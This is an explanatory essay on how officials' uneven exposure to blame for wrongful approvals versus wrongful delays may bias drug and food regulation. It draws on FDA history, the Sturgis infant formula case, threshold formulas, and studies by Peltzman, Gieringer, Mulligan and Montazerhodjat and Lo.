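# Asymmetric error costs and career incentives of public safety inspectors

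## Two kinds of mistake and who answers for them

Governments employ officials to decide whether a drug may go on sale, a food plant may keep running, or an aircraft may fly. These officials work from incomplete evidence and can make two kinds of mistake. They can let through something that harms people, or hold back something that would have done more good than harm. The public bears the loss either way, but the official suffers only if somebody notices the mistake and blames them for it, which happens far more often with some mistakes than with others. Economists, political scientists and former regulators have argued for decades about how this affects officials' decisions. Critics of drug regulation mostly conclude that it makes officials too strict, while in other industries the usual complaint is that officials were too lenient with the firms they oversaw. The United States and Britain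 now also have government bodies that test advanced AI models, whose staff have their own careers to consider.

In the early 1980s, Henry Miller, a physician, led the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) team that reviewed recombinant human insulin, the first drug made with gene-splicing techniques. As Miller tells it in an article for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, the team was ready to recommend approval four months after the application arrived, when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign, saying that if anything went wrong, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly." The supervisor then went on vacation, and Miller got the signature from the next person up. By this account, Miller and the supervisor agreed about the evidence and differed only over how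 a mistake would affect the people who signed. The account is Miller's alone, and the article argues for handing most drug review to private bodies.

FDA investigators spent 20 to 24 September 2021 at an Abbott Laboratories plant in Sturgis, Michigan, that made powdered infant formula. Their inspection report, later quoted by Good Morning America, recorded that Abbott had not kept a building "in a clean and sanitary condition". The plant kept running. The fullest account of the visit is *The Food and Drug Administration's Inspection and Recall Process Should Be Improved* (2024), an audit by the inspector general of HHS, the FDA's parent department. On the first day of the inspection, the FDA logged a complaint about an infant who had drunk formula from Sturgis and had a *Cronobacter* infection, which is rare but sometimes deadly in newborns. The staff who handled the complaint did not know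 that colleagues were at the plant, and did not tell them. In October a whistleblower wrote to the FDA, and investigators did not return for another 102 days. This time their swabs found the bacterium, though not on surfaces that touch the product. Abbott recalled formula and stopped production in February 2022. It had about 40 percent of the US market and made about 40 percent of its supply at Sturgis, so the plant produced roughly a sixth of the country's formula. CBS News called it "the focal point of a nationwide shortage".

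Officials took blame both for acting too slowly against the plant and for the empty shelves. The Washington Times (2024) reported on documents that a member of Congress released to show that the administration had known of the shortage months before it acted. None of this proves that anyone at the FDA distorted a decision to protect a career. The auditors traced the delays to a vacant post, an accidentally archived email, mailroom problems and a COVID-19 outbreak at the plant. But the case does show that an inspector, unlike a drug reviewer, can in effect approve something by doing nothing, because a plant stays open until someone acts, while a drug stays off the market until someone signs off on it.

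### Names for the two mistakes

A *wrongful approval* is allowing a product or practice that turns out to be harmful. A *wrongful delay* is refusing or holding back a product or practice whose benefits exceed its harms, which includes closing a plant that should have stayed open.

Much of the literature uses "Type I" and "Type II" instead, which is confusing because researchers apply these terms to opposite mistakes. In statistics, a Type I error is rejecting a null hypothesis (the default assumption) that is true, and a Type II error is keeping one that is false. The labels for regulatory mistakes therefore depend on the agreed default, as Carpenter and Ting (2007) make clear in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*. If the default is that a new drug is not good enough to sell, wrongful approval is Type I. Carpenter and Ting use the term that way, as does Miller in the Hoover article.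 In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, a study of AI regulation, Kaivanto (2025) takes the default to be that an innovation leaves risk at its present level, so Type I is wrongly blocking an innovation and Type II is wrongly allowing one.

The split does not follow political lines. Williams (2018) attacks the FDA on much the same grounds as Miller but labels the errors the other way round. CEI's *Tensions within the FDA*, a post from a free-market advocacy group, defines Type I as wrongful rejection, then quotes Miller without comment on officials who avoid "Type I errors at any cost", by which he means wrongful approvals. Work under Miller's name is also inconsistent. The line under the title of *The FDA's Dr. Nos* (Cohrssen and Miller, 2016) blames the agency's "fear of Type II errors", which makes sense only if Type II means wrongful approval.

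### The public's rule and the official's

Suppose the evidence leaves a probability p that a product is harmful. Let H be the public's loss from a wrongful approval, compared with having refused, and D its loss from a wrongful delay, compared with having approved. Approving costs the public pH on average. Refusing costs it (1 − p)D. Approval is the better choice when pH is smaller than (1 − p)D, which rearranges to:

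p < D / (D + H)

The right-hand side is the public's *approval threshold*, the highest probability of harm at which approval makes sense. If a wrongful approval does nine times the damage of a wrongful delay (H = 9, D = 1), the threshold is 1/10. The official should approve anything with less than a 10% chance of being harmful and refuse the rest.

Kaivanto reaches the same rule from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise. The official divides the probability of seeing the evidence if the product is harmful by the probability of seeing it if the product is harmless, and intervenes when that ratio exceeds the prior odds of harmlessness multiplied by D/H. By Bayes' rule, the two conditions are equivalent. Kaivanto's version has the advantage of separating strictness from *discriminability*, which measures how well the available tests distinguish harmful products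 from harmless ones. Formula makers, for instance, test 30 samples of 10 grams each for *Cronobacter*. A production run can reach 60,000 pounds, so the test covers about one part in 90,000, and a former FDA official told Congress that the chance of finding contamination this way is "virtually zero". A clean result from such a test should hardly change p, however strict the official is.

Now let the official care only about blame. A wrongful approval brings blame with probability a, a wrongful delay with probability b, and the blame, when it comes, is in proportion to the damage. The official compares apH with b(1 − p)D and approves when:

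p < bD / (bD + aH)

With H = 9 and D = 1 as before, if an official's wrongful approvals come to light with probability a = 0.9 and wrongful delays with probability b = 0.1, the threshold drops from 10% to 0.1/8.2, or about 1.2%. For a product with a 5% chance of harm, the public's expected loss is 0.45 from approval and 0.95 from refusal, so approval is better for the public. The official's expected losses are about 0.41 and 0.10, so the official refuses it. If the two probabilities are swapped, so that a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, the threshold rises to 50%. The official will then approve a product with a 30% chance of harm, although the public's expected loss from approval is nearly four times its expected loss from refusal.

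The damage ratio H/D sits in both formulas, so a large H is a perfectly good reason to be strict. If a wrongful approval did 99 times the damage of a wrongful delay, the public's own threshold would be 1%, and the official who stops at 1.2% would be slightly too lenient. *Excessive caution* means a threshold below the one that minimises total expected harm to the public, and nobody can read it off from strictness alone. What creates bias in this model is the gap between a and b. If they are equal they cancel, whether both are 0.9 or both 0.05, and the official follows the public's rule out of pure self-interest. In terms of odds, the official's threshold is the public's multiplied by b/a. A ratio below one produces excessive caution. A ratio above one produces one form of *deference*, which means giving the regulated firm more benefit of the doubt than the evidence warrants. (The other form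 is an inspection too weak to find anything.)

The argument depends partly on the assumption that blame grows with damage, but an official may lose the same job over ten deaths as over ten thousand. The formula still works if a and b stand for expected blame per unit of damage. In that case, an official could be biased even if equally likely to hear about either mistake, because the punishment stops growing while the harm does not.

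Few officials care about nothing except blame. Suppose one gives equal weight to the public's losses and to the losses that come back as blame. The thresholds move back toward 10%, though not all the way:

| Chance of blame for a wrongful approval (a) and a wrongful delay (b) | Threshold if only blame counts | Threshold if public losses count equally |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.9, b = 0.1 | 1.2% | 6.0% |
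| a = 0.5, b = 0.5 | 10% | 10% |
| a = 0.1, b = 0.9 | 50% | 16.1% |

A conscientious official still has the bias, but in a weaker form. Later models of reputation complicate this, because an official can mean well and still want to look competent.

### Whose suffering gets traced to a decision

Critics of the FDA treat it as nearly self-evident that a is large and b is small. In remarks that Econlib reprinted, the economist Milton Friedman said that an FDA employee who approves another thalidomide, the sedative that caused birth defects, will lose their job, but nobody will know about the millions of people whom a rejected drug might have saved. The essay *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs* makes the same point with an imaginary boy called Tommy. If a new drug kills Tommy, reporters interview his grieving parents and people blame the officials who approved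 it. If he dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured, his parents probably never learn that the drug existed.

The first Tommy is an *identifiable victim*, a person whom others can name and whose injury they can connect to a decision. The second is a *statistical victim*, who appears only as part of the difference between how many people died and how many would have died otherwise. CEI's *Deadly Overcaution* tries to make such people visible by asking how many died waiting the day before the FDA announced a life-saving approval. The question is fair, but the answer is at best a number and does not identify the people who died.

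Approvals also leave more evidence behind than refusals. An approval has a date and a signature, and once the product is in use, investigators can examine injuries, complaints and sales figures. A refused product never reaches the people it might have helped or hurt, so there is no record of its effects on them, and those who defend the refusal can always say that the product might have been dangerous. This is why critics describe wrongful approvals as self-correcting and wrongful delays as not. A writer in Pharmaceutical Executive adds that doctors and patients can correct a mistaken approval themselves by not using the drug, but can do nothing about a mistaken ban.

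The published estimates support the difference in records, though not always the conclusion that critics draw from it. Carpenter and Ting cite a well-known case of each error. Their example of wrongful approval is the painkiller Vioxx, which an FDA epidemiologist linked, in a controversial memorandum, to between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths from 1999 to 2003. Their example of wrongful delay is the late arrival in the United States of the heart drug alprenolol, a beta-blocker, which one critic of the agency held responsible for more than 10,000 deaths a year. In a footnote they call the second claim plausible, but say that it came without a rigorous statistical method and that they know of no replication. Their own analysis of data on FDA decisions measures only wrongful approvals.

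Vioxx also doesn't fit the critics' picture because its harm was hard to trace. Heart attacks are common, and no doctor looking at one patient could tell that the painkiller was to blame. The drug stayed on sale for years, until a trial in people with colon polyps showed double the control group's rate of heart attacks and strokes. For most of that time, the people it harmed were statistical victims too. By contrast, the 1976 swine flu vaccine, Miller's classic case of a wrongful approval, had a distinctive side effect, the paralysis known as Guillain-Barré syndrome. NCPA's *FDA Interest vs Public Interest*, summarising Miller's argument, puts the toll at 532 cases, 32 of them fatal. That is a tiny fraction of the deaths attributed to Vioxx, but doctors could recognise each case. A wrongful approval exposes an official to blame when the harm is unusual enough to trace, but otherwise the risk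 of blame may be quite small.

Officials can also be blamed without proof. Miller remarks that, for the official, a perceived wrongful approval is "much the same thing" as a real one. CBS News reported that bacteria in formula from the Sturgis plant had killed two infants, but according to the HHS Office of Inspector General, the FDA never directly linked any illness or death to the plant's formula.

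b is not always near zero, either. AIDS patients organised, learned which drugs the FDA was reviewing and made the agency answer for delays. Miller concedes this exception but objects that less organised patients lose their place in the queue. A current example of a public refusal is the FDA's second rejection of deramiocel, Capricor's cell therapy for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne. *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy* (Wu, 2026) reports that the agency took the unusual step of publicly accusing the company of "serious data integrity violations" that had compromised its study. Everyone can see and debate this decision, but as with any other refusal, they cannot see what the drug would have done for the patients who did not get it. The Sturgis shutdown was different because the harm from closing a formula plant shows up in shops within weeks, and parents know exactly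 what they are missing.

### What bias would look like in the data

To test whether an official is too cautious or too deferential, researchers compare the official's threshold with the public's by looking at the riskiest products the official approved. With H = 9 and D = 1, about one in ten of those should prove harmful. If almost none do, the official is refusing products the public would want, while a rate of three in ten means the official is approving products the public would refuse. The overall failure rate is not enough to infer the threshold. An agency might approve a hundred products, see two go wrong, and still have a threshold of exactly 10%, because most of the hundred were well below it. Refused products have no failure rate, so researchers need substitutes, such as the same drug's record in a country that approved it earlier. People who disagree about H and D can also disagree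 about whether the same figures show bias.

Another approach is to vary the blame while holding the evidence fixed. An official who follows the public's rule should decide the same way before and after a scandal, and whether or not a journalist is watching. The insulin story is such a test, with a sample of one. Scandals are harder to use because officials also learn from them. FDA investigators generally visited Sturgis once a year before the crisis and made six visits in the last seven months of 2022. Fear of more blame could explain the increase, but so could the discovery that the plant was riskier than they had thought. By then, Abbott was also under a court-approved agreement with the government.

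A telling sign of deference would be a threshold for acting that changes with the identity of the firm, or with what the firm can do for the official, while the hazard stays the same. A weaker sign is an inspector who records hazards but does nothing more. After an outbreak that US Department of Agriculture (USDA) officials traced partly to "inadequate sanitation practices" at a Boar's Head meat plant in Jarratt, Virginia, lawmakers criticised the department for not acting more strongly on problems its own staff had repeatedly documented, Fortune (2025) reported. That fits deference, but it would also fit inspectors who lacked the power to do more or who thought a shutdown would cost too much.

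Even a regulator with no bias toward big companies can appear to favour them. In Carpenter and Ting's model, the regulator has no career to protect and wants only products above a certain quality. Firms know more about their products than the regulator does, and they choose when to stop testing and apply. Because each trial is expensive for a small firm, it is tempted to apply early with a weak product. The regulator knows this and rejects more of its quick applications. Large firms get more benefit of the doubt, so more of their bad products are approved. The pattern reverses when development takes a long time. Carpenter and Ting found support for these predictions in FDA approvals over 25 years, so a count of failures by company size cannot by itself show whether an agency is deferring to large firms or doing its best with what firms choose to submit.

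An agency can also perform badly without being too cautious or too deferential. Excessive caution reduces wrongful approvals but increases wrongful delays, and deference does the opposite, but poor tests and lost complaints increase both. At Sturgis, the FDA missed a complaint that came in during its own inspection. Changing who gets blamed would help there only if it led someone to fix how complaints reach investigators.

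## Evidence that the FDA held back good drugs, and whether it was too strict

Most of the evidence about wrongful delay comes from American drug regulation, and most of that concerns a law Congress passed in 1962. Critics blame the law for a *drug lag*, in which useful medicines reach a country later than they reached another country, or later than they would have in an earlier period, or never arrive. Several critics have tried to measure the harm from the lag. Even a perfect measurement would not show why the lag happened, because officials who refuse a drug may be protecting themselves or may be applying the standard of proof that Congress wrote.

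### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

A 1938 act required companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the agency did not reject the application within sixty days, the company could start selling. Doing nothing therefore amounted to approval for a drug reviewer in the 1950s, much as it does for a food inspector. Companies could also give unapproved drugs to doctors for "investigational" use, with almost no supervision.

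The William S. Merrell Company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide under these rules. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who handled the application, considered the testing inadequate and kept asking for more. Meanwhile, evidence emerged in Germany and Australia that the drug caused severe limb defects in babies whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy, and Merrell withdrew the application. The drug harmed some 10,000 children worldwide. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal, so other reviewers could see that a colleague had become a national hero for withholding approval of a drug.

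Thalidomide did some harm in the United States too. Seidman's 1977 account of the dispute over drug regulation, *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, reports that 1,200 American physicians received more than 2.5 million tablets under the investigational exemption. About 20,000 patients got the drug, including 624 who were reported to be pregnant, and ten babies had deformities.

The 1962 amendments required companies to get the FDA's permission before testing a drug on people, and the accompanying rules required the patients' consent. To sell the drug, a company now had to show that it was effective as well as safe, with "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". Silence from the FDA no longer counted as approval. Applications grew much longer. The drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for one product in 1938 and 430 pages for another in 1958. Its 1968 application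 for the anaesthetic ketamine ran to about 72,000 pages in 167 volumes.

Hooper and Henderson (2024), in *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, argue that the 1962 law had almost nothing to do with the tragedy that produced it. Thalidomide worked well as a sedative, and the FDA already had the power to refuse unsafe drugs. They also repeat a former colleague's claim that Kelsey's delay was partly due to mislaying some of Merrell's papers, but this is second-hand and hard to check. They are right that a test of effectiveness would not have stopped thalidomide. But the American victims got the drug through the investigational exemption, which the 1962 law tightened.

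### What people inside the agency said

In 1974 the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, complained that the agency was "unable to find one instance" in its history of a congressional hearing into a failure to approve a drug. He said hearings that attacked approvals had been so frequent over the previous ten years that the FDA had not tried to count them. In the threshold formula, b was close to zero as far as Congress was concerned. In Henry Miller's story, the supervisor who would not sign a four-month insulin approval was responding to the same imbalance a few years later. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* quotes Miller's complaint that lifetime tenure should have freed civil servants to think only of the public. Since reviewers are also immune from negligence suits, they probably feared humiliation at a hearing or on television more than dismissal or a lawsuit.

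Testimony like this is good evidence that people at the FDA felt pressure to refuse drugs, but much weaker evidence of how far that pressure changed their decisions. The witnesses also had interests of their own. According to the Ford Library's guide to Schmidt's papers, he took over an agency whose employees had complained about it to Congress. An FDA oral history reports that some of them, John Nestor and several other reviewers, testified at a hearing in August 1974 that they had felt pressure to approve drugs that, in their view, had not been shown to be effective and had been shown to be unsafe. So in the same year, the commissioner reported pressure to refuse drugs and reviewers reported pressure to approve them. These accounts could both be true, since a commissioner deals with Congress while a reviewer deals with supervisors and companies, but they cannot both describe the agency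 as a whole.

FDA staff also told Seidman a story that fits neither account. They said that one person with the power to block heart drugs distrusted anything a drug company said and thought there were already enough drugs on the market. The FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972. The staff attributed this to that person's convictions, which a table of approvals could not distinguish from fear of blame.

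### Peltzman's estimate

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman published the first serious cost-benefit study of the 1962 law. Some of the study's steps are stronger than others.

Peltzman first forecast how many new drugs would have appeared without the law. He modelled the number of *new chemical entities* (drugs with a new active ingredient) as a response to growth in the demand for medicines, and found that the relationship changed after 1962. According to *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021), his result was that the law cut the number from about 41 a year to 16. American introductions also fell by 54 percent relative to British ones.

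Losing 25 drugs a year matters only if they were useful, so Peltzman next tried to estimate their value using *consumer surplus*, the difference between what something is worth to its buyers and what they pay for it. Suppose a patient would pay $10 for a pill that costs $4. If the pill works, the patient is $6 better off, and a law that keeps it off the market takes away that gain. If the pill does nothing and the patient wanted it only because of false advertising, the law saves the patient $4. To find out which case was more common, Peltzman compared the demand for new drugs just after launch with the demand four years later. If companies had been fooling doctors, demand should have fallen as doctors learned the truth. Peltzman found little difference and concluded that there had been little waste for the law to prevent.

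Demand for new drugs at launch was lower after 1962. Peltzman attributed this to the law's limits on what companies could claim, which left doctors with less information, and counted it as a further loss. In Seidman's summary, the law saved consumers about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs but cost them $300–400 million by reducing the flow of drugs and information, plus about $50 million by weakening competition. Peltzman compared the net effect to a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescriptions.

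A common objection is that the number of new drugs was already falling before the law took effect, and fell in other countries too. Gieringer (1985) raises this in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, though he agrees with Peltzman that regulation did more harm than good. Chemists may have exhausted the easier research opportunities of the post-war years, or companies may have voluntarily become more careful after thalidomide. The comparison with Britain answers part of this objection, because a worldwide shortage of good ideas should have reduced British introductions as well, yet American ones fell much further. Gieringer also cites a later study by Steven Wiggins, which used only data from the 1970s and again estimated that regulation reduced the number of new drugs by 60 percent. The law likely did reduce the number of new drugs, but Peltzman's figure is probably too high because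 it attributes the whole shortfall to the law.

FDA officials argued that the raw count of new drugs was the wrong measure. At Senate hearings in 1973, they testified that the number of important new drugs had been steady for 22 years. Peltzman later replied that their criteria for importance were subjective and that an unpublished version of the same list showed a statistically significant shift.

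The step about demand is weaker than the forecast. It works only if doctors can tell from experience whether a drug is any good, and Seidman gives reasons to doubt this. Patients often get better or worse regardless of treatment, and a doctor without large controlled experiments depends heavily on what the manufacturer says. Demand for a worthless drug could therefore hold steady for years, and Peltzman's test would detect no waste. Gieringer similarly points out that worthless and even harmful patent medicines were often extremely lucrative. Peltzman read the lower demand after 1962 as a loss of information, but demand would fall in the same way if doctors had stopped hearing exaggerated claims. The law also made companies run controlled trials, which doctors had mostly lacked. A reliable trial helps every later patient and doctor, and Peltzman's method does not count that benefit separately.

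Peltzman also tried to count avoided disasters. According to Gieringer, he estimated the benefits of fewer drug casualties at under $50 million a year, against about $200 million in costs from delays to especially effective drugs. These figures are close to guesswork, since nobody knew how often a disaster like thalidomide would occur.

Peltzman's totals, accurate or not, measure the effect of a law. Seidman points out that Peltzman never suggested FDA officials were at fault. If Congress set the standard of proof too high, officials with no career worries would have produced the same drug lag by following the law.

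### Comparisons with Britain

At the 1973 hearings, senators attacked Peltzman for being unable to name valuable drugs that Americans were missing. "Name one," the chairman, Gaylord Nelson, told him. William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, could name many. He listed the drugs introduced in the United States and Britain from 1962 to 1971 and found that Britain had considerably more. He examined the medical evidence for most of them and surveyed doctors in both countries. British doctors considered the drugs important. Most American doctors had not heard of them, though those who had generally wanted them. Wardell concluded that the United States had "lost more than it has gained" from its greater caution. Peltzman wanted Congress to repeal the amendments, but Wardell wanted to keep a regulator and have it release drugs sooner and monitor them afterwards.

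The FDA initially said that Americans lacked no significant drug "known to be safe and effective". Seidman calls this close to a tautology, because a drug became "known" to be safe and effective when the FDA accepted the evidence for it. But in September 1974, after Wardell's work, Richard Crout, who ran the FDA's Bureau of Drugs, appeared beside Wardell at another Senate hearing and retracted the earlier statements. This admission is among the best evidence that the lag was real, because agencies rarely make such admissions against their own interest. Wardell told the same hearing that the FDA had improved markedly.

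Practolol, one of the drugs missing from the American market, turned out to be harmful. It was a beta-blocker like alprenolol, sold in Britain, and Peltzman had mentioned it to the senators. It seemed to suit some patients with asthma or heart failure who could not take the beta-blocker that Americans had. Gieringer's table of drug disasters lists about 1,000 British casualties from 1969 to 1975, and British doctors discovered the side effects only after 250,000 patient-years of use. The FDA deserves little credit for protecting Americans, since nobody had ever asked it to approve practolol, and no ordinary trial would have found the problem. Americans avoided the harm because other people took the drug first. Still, a country that waits does learn from such experience abroad, and a simple count of missing drugs would wrongly treat practolol's absence as a loss.

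*FDA Drug Approval* (1980), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that 13 of the 14 important drugs GAO selected had been available in at least one foreign country before the United States. Sodium valproate, an epilepsy drug, had reached Swiss patients about six years before American ones. This is weak evidence that the FDA was slow, because it compares one country with the fastest of several others. GAO visited nine foreign countries, and if all ten regulators had been equally quick, each would have come first with only one or two of the 14 drugs. Approval times are stronger evidence, and they were considerably shorter in all the countries visited except Sweden.

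GAO's figures also separate the time a drug spends in review from the time it spends in development. Of 132 applications that companies submitted in 1975, the FDA had approved 69 by May 1979. Those approvals took 20 months on average, and the FDA accounted for 17 of those months. Only one drug was approved within the legal limit of about six months. Development had slowed by far more. According to Gieringer, it had gone from a couple of years in the early 1960s to most of a decade by 1976, and the cost of a new drug had risen at least tenfold. A nervous reviewer can delay an application, but most of the extra years went into trials that the law required before a company could apply, though reviewers had some say over how much testing was enough.

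The major causes of slow drug reviews that GAO listed include vague guidelines, disagreements over science, slow feedback from the FDA and incomplete applications from companies. GAO put intense scrutiny by Congress and consumers, and the FDA's "conservative approach", further down among other factors, and did not find that fear explained most of the delay.

### Estimates in lives

Peltzman had valued drugs by what people spent on them, so Gieringer tried to count deaths instead. The best-known single case is again a beta-blocker, timolol, which the FDA approved in November 1981 for preventing second heart attacks. A trial published seven months earlier had shown that it could save an estimated 6,500 to 10,000 American lives a year. At that rate, the seven-month delay comes to about 4,000 to 5,800 deaths. But Wardell had argued that clinical evidence for this use of beta-blockers existed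 as early as 1974. Counting from then, Gieringer gets 45,000 to 70,000 deaths.

The estimate therefore varies twelvefold depending on when one thinks the evidence became good enough, which is the point in dispute. The larger figure depends on assuming that an official in 1974 should have acted on evidence much weaker than the 1981 trial, and that doctors would have prescribed the drugs widely straight away. Gieringer concedes in a footnote that propranolol, another beta-blocker, was already on the American market and that doctors were free to give it to heart attack patients, although they were usually reluctant to prescribe drugs for unapproved purposes. The smaller figure is more reliable, and it still amounts to several thousand deaths in seven months.

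Gieringer used death rates to estimate more broadly how many deaths delay caused. Relying partly on medical experts' best guesses, he estimated that new drugs cut annual deaths by 50 to 102 per 100,000 Americans between 1950 and 1977, mostly by treating high blood pressure and preventing strokes. If every such benefit had arrived a year later, he calculated, between 37,000 and 76,000 more people would have died per decade. He then scaled this to the FDA's review times for important drugs, which averaged 8 to 19 months, and left out tuberculosis drugs for the lower estimates. This gave 21,000 to 120,000 deaths per decade.

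On the other side, Gieringer counted the drug disasters that happened abroad but not in the United States. Over thirty years, major drug accidents killed about 5,100 people worldwide and disabled 18,000. If Americans had been harmed at the same rate as people in other developed countries, about 1,000 more would have died and 8,000 more would have been injured. Gieringer estimated that the FDA's extra strictness prevented 5,000 casualties per decade, or 10,000 in the worst case, which is more than his own totals imply.

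Gieringer's estimate of the harm counts the FDA's entire review time, as if the alternative were no review, while his estimate of the benefits counts only what the FDA provided beyond foreign regulators. Correcting this mismatch makes little difference. He quotes GAO's finding that approval took 6 to 18 months less in four of five foreign countries, and using that gap in his calculation gives roughly 16,000 to 114,000 deaths, nearly the same range as before.

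A bigger problem, which Gieringer acknowledges, is that most of the drugs behind these savings were approved before 1962, when delays were short. The estimate therefore describes the harm delay would do if later drugs were as valuable as the great ones of the 1950s. Some drugs were also held back by something other than approval. Gieringer notes that doctors under-used blood pressure drugs for more than a decade, until a public education campaign in the 1970s. The casualty table also cannot include the bad drugs that companies never tried to sell in America because they expected the FDA to refuse them. The harm from delay could be several times smaller than Gieringer thought and still exceed the benefits he counted, but he could not count them all, and the rest might be large.

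### Generics and COVID-19 vaccines

Mulligan looks for cases where the cost of delay is easier to tell. One is generics, copies of drugs whose patents have run out. Patients have already used these drugs for years, so a slow approval does little to protect them from ineffective medicine. The law gave the FDA 180 days to decide on a generic, but by 2015 the median approval took 42 months. After Scott Gottlieb became commissioner in May 2017 and gave priority to competition, monthly approvals rose from 54 to 73. Over the next two years, retail drug prices fell 1.5 percent relative to other prices, after rising 3.7 percent in the previous two years.

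Cheaper generics also reduce the profits that reward companies for inventing drugs, and Mulligan's model allows for this. The first generic competitor for a drug does slightly more harm than good, while the second and third bring clear gains. Overall, Mulligan estimates that the extra competition from 2012 to 2020 was worth about one percent of what these drugs earned before their patents expired. This is smaller than the loss Peltzman found, which Mulligan puts at about eight percent of industry revenue. Approvals and prices are also only loosely linked. In the two years after Gottlieb left, approvals slowed to 61 a month and prices fell faster, by 5.1 percent. Generics provide very little evidence about officials' motives, since the FDA had thousands of applications waiting and blamed a shortage of reviewers.

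Mulligan estimates what another six months of waiting for COVID-19 vaccines would have cost the United States. The simplest estimate is $0.47 trillion. It assumes 500,000 deaths a year, a vaccine that prevents 90 percent of them, and a value of $2.1 million per death, which is well below the usual $10 million or so because most of those who died were old or already ill. A second estimate adds the economic and social activity that people give up while they wait. If the vaccine's arrival raises private production by 3 to 10 percent, the total is about $0.7 trillion to $2 trillion.

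These figures put a monetary value on a hypothetical delay and are not a finding that the FDA delayed. Moderna settled on its vaccine's genetic sequence on 13 January 2020, and the FDA authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later, when experts had been predicting at least a year to eighteen months. The calculation also relies on knowing that the vaccines worked, which nobody knew in the summer of 2020 because the trials were unfinished. An earlier release with weaker evidence might have persuaded fewer people to take the vaccine, and a failure could have damaged trust in later ones. Mulligan leaves the value of the FDA's reputation to future research. The example does show that D, the public's loss from a wrongful delay, can occasionally be enormous, so a threshold that suits an ordinary drug may be far too strict in a pandemic.

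### Whether the standard of proof was too strict

The studies discussed so far compare the consequences of different regimes. A more direct approach is to work out how much evidence the FDA should demand and check whether it demands more. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) did this for 25 of the leading causes of death in the United States in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*

They study the *significance level* of a clinical trial, which is the probability that a drug with no effect will pass by luck. The usual level for a one-sided test is 2.5%. This differs from the approval threshold in the earlier formula, which is a probability that the product is harmful given the evidence. Converting one to the other requires knowing how many of the drugs in trials work. Suppose half do, and the trial detects 90% of them. Then fewer than 3% of the drugs that pass are useless. If only one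 drug in ten works, 20% of the drugs that pass the same test are useless.

*Bayesian decision analysis* puts a cost on each mistake, assigns a prior probability to each state of the world, and picks the trial with the lowest expected cost. Montazerhodjat and Lo measure cost in lost health. They write the expected cost of a trial (with some of the symbols simplified here) as:

p₀c₁ × [ N·Φ(−λ) + N·r·Φ(λ − s) + n(1 + γNr) ]

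Here p₀ is the prior probability that the drug is useless, which they set at one half. N is the number of people with the disease, and n is the number of patients in each arm of the trial. The harm to each patient from a useless drug's side effects is c₁, which they set at 0.07 for every disease, on a scale where 0 is no loss of health and 1 is death. The severity of the disease, c₂, is on the same scale. With even prior odds, r is c₂/c₁. The drug passes if its trial score is above a critical value, λ. Useless drugs score 0 on average and effective ones score s, which grows with the size of the trial. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ(−λ) is the significance level.

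The first term in the brackets is the cost of wrongful approval, in which a useless drug passes and its side effects reach N patients. The second is the cost of refusing an effective drug, which leaves N patients with their disease. The third covers the trial itself: some patients in it take a useless drug, and if the drug works, everyone else waits longer for each extra patient the trial enrols (γ sets the size of this delay). For a trial of a given size, the cost is lowest when:

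λ = s/2 − ln(r)/s

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, r is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the best critical value lies halfway between the average scores of useless and effective drugs. A more severe disease raises r and lowers the critical value. Pancreatic cancer has a severity of 0.71, about ten times c₁, and the best trial for it has an s of about 2.8. The formula then gives a critical value of about 0.6, compared with the conventional 1.96. A useless drug would exceed 0.6 in 27.9% of trials.

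| Disease | Severity (c₂) | Americans affected | Optimal significance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 23,000 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 78,000 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 290,000 | 14.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1 million | 5.1% |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 8.9 million | 3.3% |
| Breast cancer | 0.05 | 3.9 million | 1.4% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 23.7 million | 1.3% |
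| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 3.7 million | 1.2% |

The optimal level is above 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases, so the conventional test is too strict for them and too lenient for the other five. Those five, which include the extremely common diabetes, chronic kidney disease and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, account for about three-quarters of all the cases in the study. Whether the FDA's standard looks too strict overall therefore depends on whether one counts diseases or patients.

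The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), reaches the same conclusion. It replaces the single figures with ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

The figure for pancreatic cancer should not be taken too literally because, as Montazerhodjat and Lo show, it is very sensitive to the prior. If the chance that a drug works is 60% instead of 50%, the optimal level rises to 51.2%, so a useless drug would pass more often than not. A lower prior would reduce the optimal level just as sharply. If only one drug in ten worked and the FDA kept the 27.9% level, about 72% of the pancreatic cancer drugs it approved would be useless. The prior might also change if the test became easier. Companies decide what to submit, as Carpenter and Ting emphasise, and an easier test would encourage them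 to submit weaker drugs.

The model also counts the harm to each patient of rejecting an effective drug as the full severity of the disease, as if the drug would have cured it, yet it assumes that the drug's effect is small, one eighth of a standard deviation. If an effective drug relieved only a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, r would be about 1, and with a trial of the same size the optimal level would fall from 27.9% to about 8%, still more than three times the conventional 2.5%. For many of the milder diseases in the table, a similar correction would lower the optimum to well below 2.5%.

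However, a pharmacist whom Hooper and Henderson quote says the FDA requires at least two adequately powered trials. A useless drug would pass two independent tests at the 2.5% level only about once in 1,600 tries, which is a much stricter standard than any in the table.

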